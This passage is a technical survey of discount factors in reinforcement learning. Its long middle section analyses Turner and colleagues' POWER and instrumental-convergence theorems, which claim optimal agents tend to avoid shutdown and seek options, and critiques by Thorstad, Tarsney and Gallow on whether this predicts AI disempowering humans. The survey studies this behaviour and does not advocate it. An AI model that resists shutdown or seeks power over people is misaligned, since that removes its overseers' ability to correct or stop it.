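Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait one step for a reward of 1 + ε, where ε > 0. Waiting is Blackwell-optimal, but the agent prefers it only when γ is above a threshold of 1/(1+ε), which is 0.909 for ε = 0.1 and 0.999 for ε = 0.001. Equivalently, the agent takes the earlier reward whenever ε is smaller than (1−γ)/γ. The quantity (1−γ)/γ is the interest rate that corresponds to γ, so the agent refuses any investment that returns less. Each reward function has a threshold below 1, but no γ below 1 exceeds all of these thresholds, so a decision process without a reward function doesn't determine how close to 1 γ must be.

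Unknown dynamics cause the same problem even when the rewards are known. Suppose that the agent can move to a state that pays 1 once, after which it gets nothing. Alternatively, it can try to enter a state that pays 1 on every step for ever. Each try takes one step and succeeds with probability p, and after a failure the agent is back where it started. Let X be the value of trying until it works. Then

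X = γ[ p/(1−γ) + (1−p)X ], so X = γp / [ (1−γ)(1−γ+γp) ].

The single reward arrives after one step, so it is worth γ. Trying is better when X > γ, which simplifies to

p > (1−γ)² / (1−γ+γ²).

| γ | Smallest ε worth one more step of waiting | Smallest p worth trying for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |

The last column shrinks with the square of 1 − γ. At γ = 0.999, a one-in-a-million chance of success per step is just about worth pursuing, even though success takes a million steps on average and the effective horizon is only a thousand. The agent has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding within that horizon, but success is then worth about a thousand.

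An agent that does not know p cannot calculate the threshold, and it cannot learn the threshold from any finite number of failed tries. A thousand failures are compatible with p = 0.0001, where trying is Blackwell-optimal, and with p = 0, where the single reward is better at every γ above 0. How the agent should act while it is still learning is a separate problem that needs a different definition of "optimal".

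Grand-Clément and Petrik partly avoid this problem by using robust MDPs, in which the analyst specifies a set of possible transition probabilities and judges each policy by its worst case. They prove that a Blackwell discount factor still exists if the set for each state-action pair is a polytope and the worst case can be chosen separately for each pair. If p is known to lie between 0.001 and 0.1, the worst case for trying is 0.001 and the threshold is about 0.97. If the range includes 0, the worst case is that trying never works, so the agent should always take the single reward, and the threshold exists only because the analyst chose to judge policies by their worst case.

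### Finite families of problems

The difficulty disappears if there are only finitely many candidate environments and reward functions, because each combination has its own γ_bw below 1, and the largest of these is also below 1. Limits on size and denominators help for the same reason. For a given number of states, there are only finitely many ways to choose whole-number rewards up to W and transition probabilities that are multiples of 1/M.

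*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) applies discounting to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It treats each question as a decision process in which each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), up to a maximum length H. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ below 1, a correct answer is worth more if it comes sooner, so training should discourage needlessly long reasoning.

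A low γ also carries a risk because it rewards speed at the expense of accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, two policies always reach the goal but differ in how long they take, and a third gets there sooner but succeeds only with probability p. If p is 0.9 and the better of the two reliable policies takes one or two more steps than the faster policy, with equal probability, the reliable policy is worth (γ² + γ³)/2 and the faster one 0.9γ. The faster policy has the higher value when γ is below about 0.93.

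Close to 1 this cannot happen. Ayoub and colleagues show that the value of a policy with success probability p, whose successful attempts take L steps on average, is

p · [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)],

up to an error of at most (1−γ)²(H−1)(H−2)/2. As γ approaches 1, the probability of success dominates, and length matters only between equally accurate policies. A Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers. For any finite set of questions and policies, one γ below 1 achieves this on every question.

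Ayoub and colleagues report that training with a discount substantially shortened answers on several sets of maths problems, including GSM8K and MATH, while matching the accuracy of undiscounted training. They discounted only the reasoning tokens, and gave the discounted runs more attempts per question so that all methods processed a similar number of tokens. The results are consistent with the theory, but average accuracy could match even if γ was not above the threshold for every question. A γ that works for every question in one set also may not work for a new set.

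### Games and risk-sensitive control

Blackwell optimality extends to some games with little change. Gaubert and colleagues and Allamigeon and colleagues study games between two players with opposite interests, where each state is assigned to one player, who chooses the move there. A pair of policies is Blackwell-optimal if, at every γ close enough to 1, neither player can do better by changing policy. Once one player's policy is fixed, the other player faces an ordinary MDP. Allamigeon and colleagues use this to turn a bound for MDPs into a bound for games. They also compare only policies that differ in a single state, which gives simpler polynomials than comparing every pair.

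Risk-sensitive objectives are harder to analyse. In *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control*, Pitera and Stettner (2026) replace the expected discounted sum E[S] with (1/θ) ln E[exp(θS)]. A negative θ penalises variable rewards, and as θ approaches 0 the formula approaches the ordinary expectation. Discounting shrinks the rewards n steps ahead by γⁿ, which affects the agent's choices in the same way as shrinking θ. The agent at step n therefore behaves like a new agent with risk parameter θγⁿ, and is closer to risk-neutral. Its optimal policy may change over time, so there are infinitely many policies to compare, and the argument about finitely many ties no longer works.

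Pitera and Stettner describe a weaker result that still holds if every state can follow every other in one step, whatever the agent does. For each n, if γ is above some threshold below 1, the rule that a discount-optimal agent uses at step n is optimal for the risk-sensitive average when applied at every step. The threshold may depend on n, and the resulting policy need not be optimal for the discounted problem itself. The order of the limits also matters, because the agent becomes almost indifferent to risk as n grows with γ fixed, but keeps its original attitude to risk as γ approaches 1 with n fixed.

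### Whether to discount at all

The dispute over discounting concerns problems in which γ is artificial, rather than representing a real preference or chance that the process ends. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that such problems should use average reward if they continue indefinitely, as in managing a warehouse or cooling a data centre. Dewanto and Gallagher also favour average reward, but describe the advantages of discounting in more detail.

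Without discounting, basic value iteration may not converge. Discounted methods work the same way whether or not the agent can get permanently stuck in one part of the environment, while the simpler average-reward methods assume that every starting state has the same long-run average reward. A lower γ also makes estimates from limited data less variable. In environments where rewards are rare, an agent may perform better with a γ that is too low in theory, because the benefit of better estimates outweighs the harm from a shorter horizon.

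However, the right γ depends on the environment and is hard to find even when the dynamics and reward are known. In a grid-navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found a critical value of about 0.83, above which learning slowed and below which the resulting policies were worse. Setting γ as close to 1 as possible doesn't solve the problem, because rounding errors can hide small differences between policies, such as the difference of 1 − γ between the two routes with a total reward of 2.

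Naik and colleagues' more fundamental objection is that a neural network of limited size may be unable to represent an optimal policy, which has to be best from every state at once. If each policy the network can represent is better in some states and worse in others, the "best available policy" is undefined until someone decides how to weight the states.

One natural choice is to weight each state by how often the policy visits it in the long run. If d(s) is that proportion of time, then

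Σₛ d(s) V(π, s) = g/(1−γ),

because an agent that starts from this distribution has the same expected reward, g, on every step. The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for all policies, so maximising this weighted value is the same as maximising average reward, whatever γ is. This does not mean that ordinary discounted algorithms maximise average reward. They choose the action with the highest discounted value in each state, and ignore how that choice changes the time spent in other states. Naik and colleagues give the example of an agent that repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both choices take equally long to bring it back to the start, the 2 always gives a higher average, but a discounted algorithm chooses it only if γ is above about 0.87.

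The argument is weaker when there is a natural starting point, because maximising discounted value from a fixed distribution of starting states is a well-defined problem, even for a small neural network. Naik and colleagues reject this objective because an agent that runs for ever may never see its starting states again. That is a good reason when the agent controls a data centre, but not when it is a language model that starts afresh with each question.

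Average reward also can't distinguish between policies if every episode finishes in a state with no reward, because all policies then have an average of 0. Dewanto and Gallagher suggest adding a step that sends the agent from the end of each episode back to the start. On two tasks, this gave the same final performance as maximising total reward, with faster learning. But the added step can change which policy is best. Suppose an episode offers a reward of 1 after one step or 2 after five. Counting the starting state and the reset, the averages are 1/3 and 2/7, so the agent now prefers the smaller reward.

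Dewanto and Gallagher's case for average reward is strongest in environments where every policy keeps returning to every state. They claim that average-optimal policies are always Blackwell-optimal there, but this can fail when policies tie on average reward. Suppose that in state A the agent can either receive a reward of 2 and move to state B, or receive 1.5 and move to B with probability 1/2, otherwise staying in A. B gives no reward and leads back to A. Both policies average 1 per step, but the first is better at every γ below 1. Their values from A never differ by more than 1/2, so ignoring the difference may lose little in such an environment.

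The choice of discount factor can matter much more when some moves are irreversible. In the example with repeated tries, trying is optimal under average reward for any p above 0, even one in a trillion, where the expected wait is a trillion steps. At that probability, an agent with γ = 0.99 takes the single reward instead, which is a mistake only if γ is artificial.

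## What optimal policies share across many reward functions

Turner and colleagues developed their theory of what is optimal under most reward functions to examine the instrumental convergence thesis. This older hypothesis holds that agents with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, such as gathering resources and avoiding shutdown.

### Optimality probability

The optimality probability of an action is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes it, given a discount factor and a probability distribution over reward functions. Suppose each state's reward in the two-room environment is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or enter the terminal state. As γ approaches 0, only the next step's reward matters. The two entrances and the terminal state are equally likely to have the highest reward, so each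 first move is optimal with probability 1/3.

If the agent maximises average reward, only the states where it ends up matter. Let x be the reward in the terminal state. Going right is worth the larger of the rewards at R₁ and R₂, which is below x with probability x². Going left is worth the reward at L₁ or the average of the rewards at L₁ and L₂, whichever is larger. The probability that this is below x is

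F(x) = 3x²/2 for x up to 1/2, and F(x) = 2x − x²/2 − 1/2 for larger x.

The terminal state is therefore the best choice with probability

∫₀¹ x² F(x) dx = 113/480 ≈ 0.235.

The agent can stay in R₁, R₂ or the terminal state, so each is equally likely to be the best place to stay. Going right is therefore optimal with probability 0.471, and going left is optimal with probability 0.294.

Changing γ alters these probabilities, but not which policies can be optimal. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function and any γ between 0 and 1, some other reward function has exactly the same optimal policies at a different discount factor γ′. If V(s) is the optimal value of state s at γ, one can define

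R′(s) = V(s) − γ′ · max E[V(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over actions. With this reward, V is also the optimal value function at γ′, and the same actions lead to the highest expected value. The discount factor therefore affects how many reward functions favour each policy, rather than whether any do.

### POWER

Optimality probability compares actions. To compare states, Turner and colleagues define POWER, which measures how well an agent can expect to do from a state, on average across reward functions:

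POWER(s, γ) = [(1−γ)/γ] · E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the optimal value from s and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent cannot influence. The weights on later steps, γ + γ² + …, add up to γ/(1−γ), so the factor in front turns the total into a weighted average per step. This keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1.

With independent uniform rewards, the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of a single draw. From R₁, the agent can spend every later step in the better of R₁ and R₂, so its POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

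In the left room, the agent can stay in L₁ but not in L₂. Starting from L₁, it can collect the larger of the two rewards on the first, third and fifth steps and so on, but it has to be in L₁ on the steps in between. The odd steps have 1/(1+γ) of the total weight and the even steps have γ/(1+γ), so

POWER(L₁, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

This falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1, because more of the weight goes to steps on which the agent has no choice. The entrance to each room has the same POWER as the state numbered 1 inside it, so we can also compare the first moves:

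| First move | Chance of being optimal, γ → 0 | Chance of being optimal, average reward | POWER of next state, γ → 0 | POWER, γ = 0.9 | POWER, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 0.333 | 0.235 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left | 0.333 | 0.294 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.583 |
| Right | 0.333 | 0.471 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

An action that seeks more POWER than another, meaning that it leads to states with higher POWER on average, is not necessarily more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example for γ = 1 in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. The state with more POWER gives access to more final outcomes, but for most reward functions it is a detour. POWER depends on how large the optimal value is, while optimality probability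 depends only on how often an action is optimal across reward functions.

### When low and high discount factors disagree

In the two-room environment, going right never seeks less POWER than going left. In other environments, the order can depend on γ. Suppose an agent has to choose between two states, A and B, and cannot come back:

- From A, it can go to any of three states, all of which lead to the same terminal state.
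- From B, it can go to only one state, but from there it can go to any of three terminal states.

A offers an early choice and B a late one. With independent uniform rewards, the best of three draws is worth 3/4 on average. In the formula for POWER, the next step has a weight of 1−γ and all later steps together have a weight of γ. This gives

POWER(A, γ) = (1−γ) · 3/4 + γ · 1/2 = 3/4 − γ/4,

POWER(B, γ) = (1−γ) · 1/2 + γ · 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

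Moving to A seeks more POWER than moving to B when γ is below 1/2, and less when γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0.1, the values are 0.725 for A and 0.525 for B, and at γ = 0.9 they are swapped. An observer who doesn't know γ therefore cannot say which action seeks more POWER, even if they fully know the dynamics and the distribution of rewards.

At high γ, only moves that are hard to undo change POWER much. Turner and colleagues show that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference is at most 0.01.

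### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

All the calculations so far have used independent uniform rewards, and a different distribution can reverse the results. If the reward is certain to be 1 in the terminal state and 0 everywhere else, the terminal state has a POWER of 1 and R₁ has a POWER of 0. Turner and colleagues therefore look for statements that don't depend on a particular distribution.

They do this by rearranging which state gets which reward. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions these rearrangements produce. With eight states and eight different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. If one state has a reward of 1 and the others 0, the orbit has only eight. A probability distribution over reward functions also has an orbit. If the rewards are independent and uniform, that orbit has one member, because rearranging the rewards doesn't change the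 distribution.

Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote. One action tends to be optimal over another if, in every orbit, at least as many members give the first action the higher optimality probability as give it to the second. Ties don't count. In the orbit with a single reward of 1, going left beats the terminal state in three cases, loses in one, and ties in four. Going left and going right each beat the other in three cases, which satisfies the definition in both directions. "Most" can therefore mean exactly half of the votes that count, or well under half of the orbit.

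The theorems also require a definition of when one set of options is larger than another. A set of visit distributions contains a copy of another set if some way of swapping states in pairs turns every member of the second set into a member of the first. Swapping L₀ with R₀, L₁ with R₁ and L₂ with R₂ turns everything the agent can do in the left room into something it can do in the right room. The reverse fails because the agent cannot stay in L₂.

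The restriction to swaps is necessary. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example with three states. One option visits them 0, 5 and 10 times, and another visits them 10, 0 and 5 times. Although rotating the states turns the first option into the second, the first is better in two of the three cases where one state has a reward of 1 and the others have 0.

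### Why the larger set of options cannot lose the vote

Let r be a reward function, and let φ(r) be the reward function after the swaps between the two rooms. Write left(r) and right(r) for the highest values the agent can get by going left or right. If going left is strictly better under r, then

right(φ(r)) ≥ left(r) > right(r) ≥ left(φ(r)).

The first inequality holds because the right room contains a copy of every option in the left room, and after the swap each copy has the reward of the original. The middle inequality is the assumption. The last holds because every option on the left after the swap matches an option on the right before the swap. Therefore, going right is strictly better under φ(r).

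Swapping twice restores the original rewards, so no two reward functions have the same φ(r). Each reward function in the orbit that favours going left has its own partner there that favours going right, so at least as many reward functions in the orbit favour going right as going left.

Going right can also be better than going left for both members of a pair. Suppose L₂ has a reward of 3, R₂ has a reward of 2 and all other rewards are 0. At γ = 0.9, an agent entering L₂ can collect the 3 on every other step, for a value of about 15.8, while an agent entering R₂ can collect the 2 on every step, for a value of 20. After the swap, the values are about 10.5 and 30, so going right is better in both cases.

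### Which results hold for every discount factor

Two of Turner and colleagues' main results hold for every γ from 0 to 1. Proposition 6.6 compares states. If the options at one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, in the sense of the vote. Under Proposition 6.9, an action that keeps more options open tends to seek more POWER and to be optimal, provided, among other conditions, that the agent can't reach the same states later by another route. The two rooms meet these conditions.

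These results require a close match between the two sets of options. Proposition 6.9 doesn't apply to the choice between the left room and the terminal state, for example, because an agent that goes left has to spend a step in L₀ before it can settle anywhere, and no swap turns this into staying in the terminal state from the first step. Thorstad (2026) nevertheless says in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that going left tends to be optimal over shutdown at every γ.

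This is not true in general. One counterexample is the orbit of a reward function that gives 0 at one state and 1 at the other seven. Going to the terminal state is better than going left if the 0 is at L₀ or L₁, because the agent has to visit both in the left room. Going left is better only if the 0 is at the terminal state, and the two choices tie in the other five cases. So at every γ strictly between 0 and 1, two reward functions in the orbit favor the terminal state and one favors going left.

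Under average reward, a single step in L₀ no longer affects the result, so the vote is tied. Theorem 6.13 uses this criterion to compare long-run outcomes, the proportions of time the agent eventually spends in each state. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. The theorem assumes that the two sets share no states with any other non-dominated long-run outcomes.

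Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states. If the agent can stay forever in either of two states, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any given one of them. A robot may still pass through the centre of a room, or even pause there, but it tends not to stay there forever. In Pac-Man, an agent that enters "game over" can never reach any other long-run outcome. If one move leads straight to "game over" and the others keep thousands of outcomes available, average-optimal policies tend to avoid that move. This is the formal basis for Turner and colleagues' claim that such policies tend to avoid shutdown.

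| Result | What it compares | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | POWER of states | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Proposition 6.9 | POWER-seeking and optimality of actions | Every γ from 0 to 1 |
| Theorem 6.13 | Sets of long-run outcomes | Average reward only |
| Corollary 6.14 | One state where the agent can stay, against all other long-run outcomes | Average reward only |

### Discount factors close to 1

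Most agents in practice have a γ below 1, so it matters whether the results for average reward also hold when γ is close to 1. The POWER results do, because POWER changes continuously with γ. An action that strictly seeks more POWER than another at γ = 1 also does so at every γ close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the question for optimality probability to future work. They conjectured that optimal policies at γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

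Turner's thesis partly answers this question by proving that, for almost all reward functions, average-optimal and Blackwell-optimal policies have the same long-run outcomes. This extends Theorem 6.13 to discount factors close enough to 1. The exceptions are reward functions under which different long-run outcomes have the same average reward. Such ties have probability zero if the rewards come from a continuous distribution, but they are common in reward functions people write by hand. The thesis gives an example with a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else, which is a natural way to describe a goal. The orbit with seven 1s and a single 0 is another exception.

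How close γ has to be to 1 also depends on the reward function, and no γ below 1 is close enough for all of them, as the earlier choice between a reward of 1 now and 1 + ε later showed. The extension therefore doesn't establish which actions are optimal for most reward functions at a fixed γ, such as 0.99.

### Agents that are not optimal

The vote argument applies even if the agent isn't optimal, as long as swapping rewards changes its choice in the right way. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) call this property retargetability in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They show that it is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies and that many decision-making methods have it, including some that involve learning.

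For example, suppose one action leads to outcome a, another lets the agent choose between outcomes b and c, and the agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. If a has a utility of 2 and b and c have a utility of 0, the agent picks a with probability 0.79. Swapping a's utility with that of b or c reduces this to 0.11, so the agent is more likely to take the action that leads to a in only one of the three arrangements. An agent that minimised its utility would also favour a in only one of three arrangements if one outcome had a lower utility than the other two. By contrast, an agent that always picked a, whatever the utilities, would not be retargetable.

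The example also suggests that the tendency should be stronger when the larger set contains more copies of the smaller one, which Turner and colleagues had left open in their original paper. In his thesis, Turner reports lower bounds under which the proportion of goals that favour power-seeking grows as more power is at stake. He also shows that strict POWER-seeking survives small departures from optimality, but says this isn't very interesting in practice because the allowed departure may be extremely small.

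A learner that doesn't fully know the dynamics may have less POWER than the theorems assume. Turner and colleagues describe an environment with 10^(10^10) actions in each state. From one state, half the actions lead to one terminal state and half to another. A second state can lead to three terminal states, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, an optimal agent has POWER 3/4 at the second state and 2/3 at the first. A learner that tries actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so the second state is worth 1/2 to it.

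Krakovna and Kramár extended this line of work to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). In May 2023, Turner added a critical note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his earlier blog post on the theorems. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems assume the agent chooses whatever maximises its reward function. In practice, the reward function is used to train the agent, and the trained agent need not have reward as its goal. Turner thought the work on retargetability treated reward functions more realistically.

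### Does the vote predict what agents will do?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that counting every member of an orbit equally is a choice. In practice, some reward functions are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify a good one. They argue that, without information about which are more likely, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking wherever the conditions of the theorems hold. They add that even careful designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't favour power-seeking.

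Thorstad argues that this is not enough to predict behaviour. In one of his examples, the agent in the two-room environment has a reward of 3 in the terminal state, 2 at L₁ and L₂, 1 at R₁ and R₂, and 0 elsewhere, so it shuts itself down. These rewards have 1,680 distinct rearrangements, and under average reward, shutdown is the best or joint best choice in only 470 of them. But the agent acts on its own rewards, not the rearranged ones. Thorstad compares this to a person deciding whether to help or rob an old lady. Reversing the person's values would favour robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would increase the number of permutations that favour a crime, but this doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one.

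The best reply to Thorstad's objection is that people understand much more about how a decent person develops values than about how an AI system does. If designers had little control over which goals emerged from training, the proportion of goals that favour avoiding shutdown would be relevant evidence. His is still a good objection to treating that proportion as a probability. The theorems do not model training, so they cannot show whether a system that learns to accept shutdown could easily have learned something else.

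### Dreamland and the choice of states

Thorstad also considers replacing the terminal state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of each room's options, so most reward functions favour going there. If Dreamland has ten states, rewards are independent and uniform, and the agent maximises average reward, entering is optimal with a probability of about 0.76, compared with 0.235 for a single terminal state.

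If this prediction is sound, designers can solve the shutdown problem by adding harmless states. But a sophisticated agent might see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case the prediction fails, and the number of states is also little evidence about ordinary shutdown. Thorstad finds the second possibility more plausible, but thinks it undermines the original argument.

Turner's thesis contains a possible reply. If an agent's utility depends on certain features of an outcome, one can compare sets of features instead of sets of outcomes. If all the states in Dreamland have the same relevant features, they count as one option, so making Dreamland larger has no effect. The rest of the world may still offer many combinations of features, in which case the argument about shutdown still holds. But this requires knowing which features the agent cares about, and the theorems were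 supposed to work without much knowledge of its goals.

The same problem arises without Dreamland, because the results depend on how a modeller divides the world into states. In a deterministic environment, one could redefine each state to include a record of all previous actions. Every action would then lead to a new state, even after shutdown, and the environment would become a tree in which every state had the same number of successors. If the rewards for these states were independent, every state would have equal POWER. The agent could then care as much about which buttons it had pressed after shutdown as about anything else, which few people would consider realistic. The two-room results also depend on an assumption about which differences can matter to the agent, but that assumption is implicit in the list of states.

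### From keeping options open to taking control

Turner and colleagues are concerned that AI systems could seek power over humans. Thorstad objects that POWER instead measures an agent's ability to achieve its own goals. An agent could seek POWER to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. The argument that AI threatens humanity needs a much stronger premise, that a wide range of agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humans. Thorstad thinks the theorems instead support a later step in the argument, that an agent already trying to disempower humans permanently would resist shutdown.

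Turner and colleagues present resource accumulation as a conjecture, and say that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also say that they do not yet understand when seeking POWER would disempower other agents, and their example environments contain no other agents. They do answer the narrower objection that only an agent with a human-like drive to survive would avoid shutdown. Their theorems show that shutdown can conflict with many goals that include no preference for survival.

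Thorstad also draws on Dmitri Gallow's paper *Instrumental divergence*. By Thorstad's account, Gallow agrees that superintelligent agents may tend to keep options open, but doubts that this gives them a reason to disempower humans. Disempowering humans could remove options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. A tendency to keep options open is also weaker than a tendency to make them as secure as possible, since an agent might avoid closing off an option without trying to stop others from closing it off.

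Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that agents don't always have to compete for power. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever any of the others suggested, all of them have complete power over the toppings. But when agents want different things and refuse to defer to each other, one agent has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Whether an agent gains options by disempowering others therefore depends on how much they would resist the agent and how much they would otherwise contribute. Neither Tarsney nor the theorems about POWER establish when the resistance would outweigh the contribution.

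### A partial vindication, and a limit

Tarsney also restates the question without discounting or rewards at each step. In his model, an agent maximises expected utility by making a series of choices that lead to one of finitely many final outcomes. Its utility function is random, with every rearrangement of utilities between outcomes equally likely and no range of utility functions ruled out. The agent almost certainly cares about some difference between outcomes. Tarsney treats power as the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about.

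If one position offers every lottery that another does and some further ones, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Gallow warns that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. Tarsney replies that his results are elementary but still informative, because they show that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain more power. When the larger set extends in every direction, the agent will always accept a small enough probability of a bad outcome in return for a chance at the position with the larger set.

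Real choices seldom have this form, since most actions open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney therefore also compares sets of lotteries after relabelling the outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do with states. He claims that a random agent is at least as likely to choose one position over another if the first position's set contains a relabelled version of the second's, and strictly more likely if the relabelled version lies in the interior of the larger set. However, he allows any permutation of the outcomes, and Turner's three-state example shows why this doesn't work.

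Rotating a lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% can produce one that gives them 60%, 10% and 30%. If the agent cares about only one outcome, and each is equally likely to be that one, it prefers the original lottery in two cases out of three. Adding a few lotteries very close to the rotated one gives a set that counts as more powerful by Tarsney's definition, but the agent still prefers the original in two cases out of three. Utility functions very close to the ones that value a single outcome satisfy all of his assumptions. His argument does work if the permutation only swaps outcomes in pairs, as Turner and colleagues require.

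Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents tend to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the other, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the rest.

| Agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
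|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the other nine | 1 | 0.92 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other nine | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers to rule it out, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers to make it more likely. Symmetry between outcomes doesn't determine which kind of agent is more common, so it can't determine which position agents tend to choose. POWER gives every state a number, but only for a specified distribution over reward functions and a specified discount factor. Turner's thesis conjectures that comparing states by orbits, which doesn't require choosing a distribution, leaves some pairs unranked.

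These limits matter less when an agent could gain something close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Almost every agent in Tarsney's model would prefer this to almost any other position, and might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. He argues that instrumental convergence could predict a great deal about the behaviour of advanced AI systems if they had a realistic chance of gaining such power, but might predict very little if they operated among many other powerful agents, where seeking power was risky and meant giving up other good outcomes.

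## Exploring unknown dynamics before the reward is revealed

The theorems about POWER assume that the agent knows its environment. An agent in an unknown environment must explore, and most exploration algorithms use rewards to decide where to look. In reward-free exploration, the agent has to gather its data before it learns the reward function.

Jin and colleagues let the agent explore for K episodes of H steps each before it receives a reward function. The rewards lie between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step. Without exploring further, the agent must then use its data to find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of episodes K it needs to do this.

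The same data must, with high probability, be good enough for every reward function at once, even one that an adversary picks after studying the data. Jin and colleagues are thinking of designers who adjust a reward by trial and error until the agent behaves as they want. An ordinary algorithm might need new data after every adjustment.

Acting at random is not enough. Suppose a corridor is 20 steps long, and at each position one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. In an episode of 20 steps, a random agent reaches the far end, where the only reward might be, with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million episodes.

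### How the algorithm explores

Some states are so hard to reach that no algorithm can learn much about them, but these states also matter least. Jin and colleagues call a state δ-significant at step h if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. They set δ = ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps. There are SH combinations of state and step, and a mistake at any of them reduces the reward by at most H. Ignoring all the insignificant ones therefore lowers the expected reward by at most SH · δ · H = ε/2.

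The algorithm then works as follows:

1. For each state s and step h, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. The value of a policy under this indicator reward is the probability that it reaches s at step h. The agent runs a standard algorithm, EULER, on this reward for a number of episodes and stores the policies that EULER produces.
2. The agent changes each stored policy so that it acts at random once it reaches its target. Together, the stored policies form a "policy cover".
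3. In each further episode, the agent draws a policy at random from the cover, follows it and records every transition.
4. When the real reward arrives, the agent estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded frequencies and computes a policy with a standard method such as value iteration.

In the two-room environment, for example, the agent learns to go right and then straight to R₂ by maximising the indicator reward for R₂ at the third step. The agent receives no outside reward during exploration, but it maximises rewards that it sets itself.

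On average, one episode in SH uses a policy aimed at a given state and step. If that target is significant, these policies on average reach it with at least half the highest possible probability, then choose uniformly among the A actions. Each action at the target therefore appears in the data at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as it would under the policy that takes it most often. This means the data cover the significant states that an optimal policy visits, whichever reward is later revealed.

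Jin and colleagues show that the estimated value of every policy is then within ε of its true value, for every reward function. If the planner finds a policy within ε of the best in the estimated model, that policy is within 3ε of the best in the true environment. The estimated values of the optimal policy and the chosen policy can each be off by ε, and the planner can add another ε.

### How many episodes are necessary

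When ε is small, the algorithm needs on the order of S²AH⁵/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ridel and Cohen credit Ménard and colleagues (2021) with a later algorithm that needs only S²AH³/ε², and they prove that no algorithm can do better if the transition probabilities may change from step to step. If the dynamics stay the same throughout an episode, Jin and colleagues proved a lower bound of S²AH²/ε², and Ridel and Cohen cite an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues (2021) that matches it.

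When the dynamics vary over time, an agent given the reward from the start needs only about SAH³/ε² episodes. Exploring without the reward therefore takes about S times as many episodes, or about 100 times as many in an environment with 100 states.

| Reward | Dynamics | Order of episodes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Any, revealed after exploration | Vary by step | S²AH³/ε² |
| Any, revealed after exploration | Same at every step | S²AH²/ε² |
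| Known from the start | Vary by step | SAH³/ε² |
| Known from the start | Same at every step | SAH²/ε² |

Ridel and Cohen's algorithm explores more efficiently by running a single learning algorithm with changing rewards, rather than a separate one for each state and step. The reward for taking action a in state s at step h is 1/(c + N), where c is a constant and N is the number of times the agent has done this before, so the agent favors what it has tried least.

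This procedure approximately maximises the sum of log μ(s, a, h), where μ is the policy's occupancy measure at each step. At the exact maximum μ*, shifting slightly towards the occupancy measure μ′ of any other policy cannot increase the sum, so

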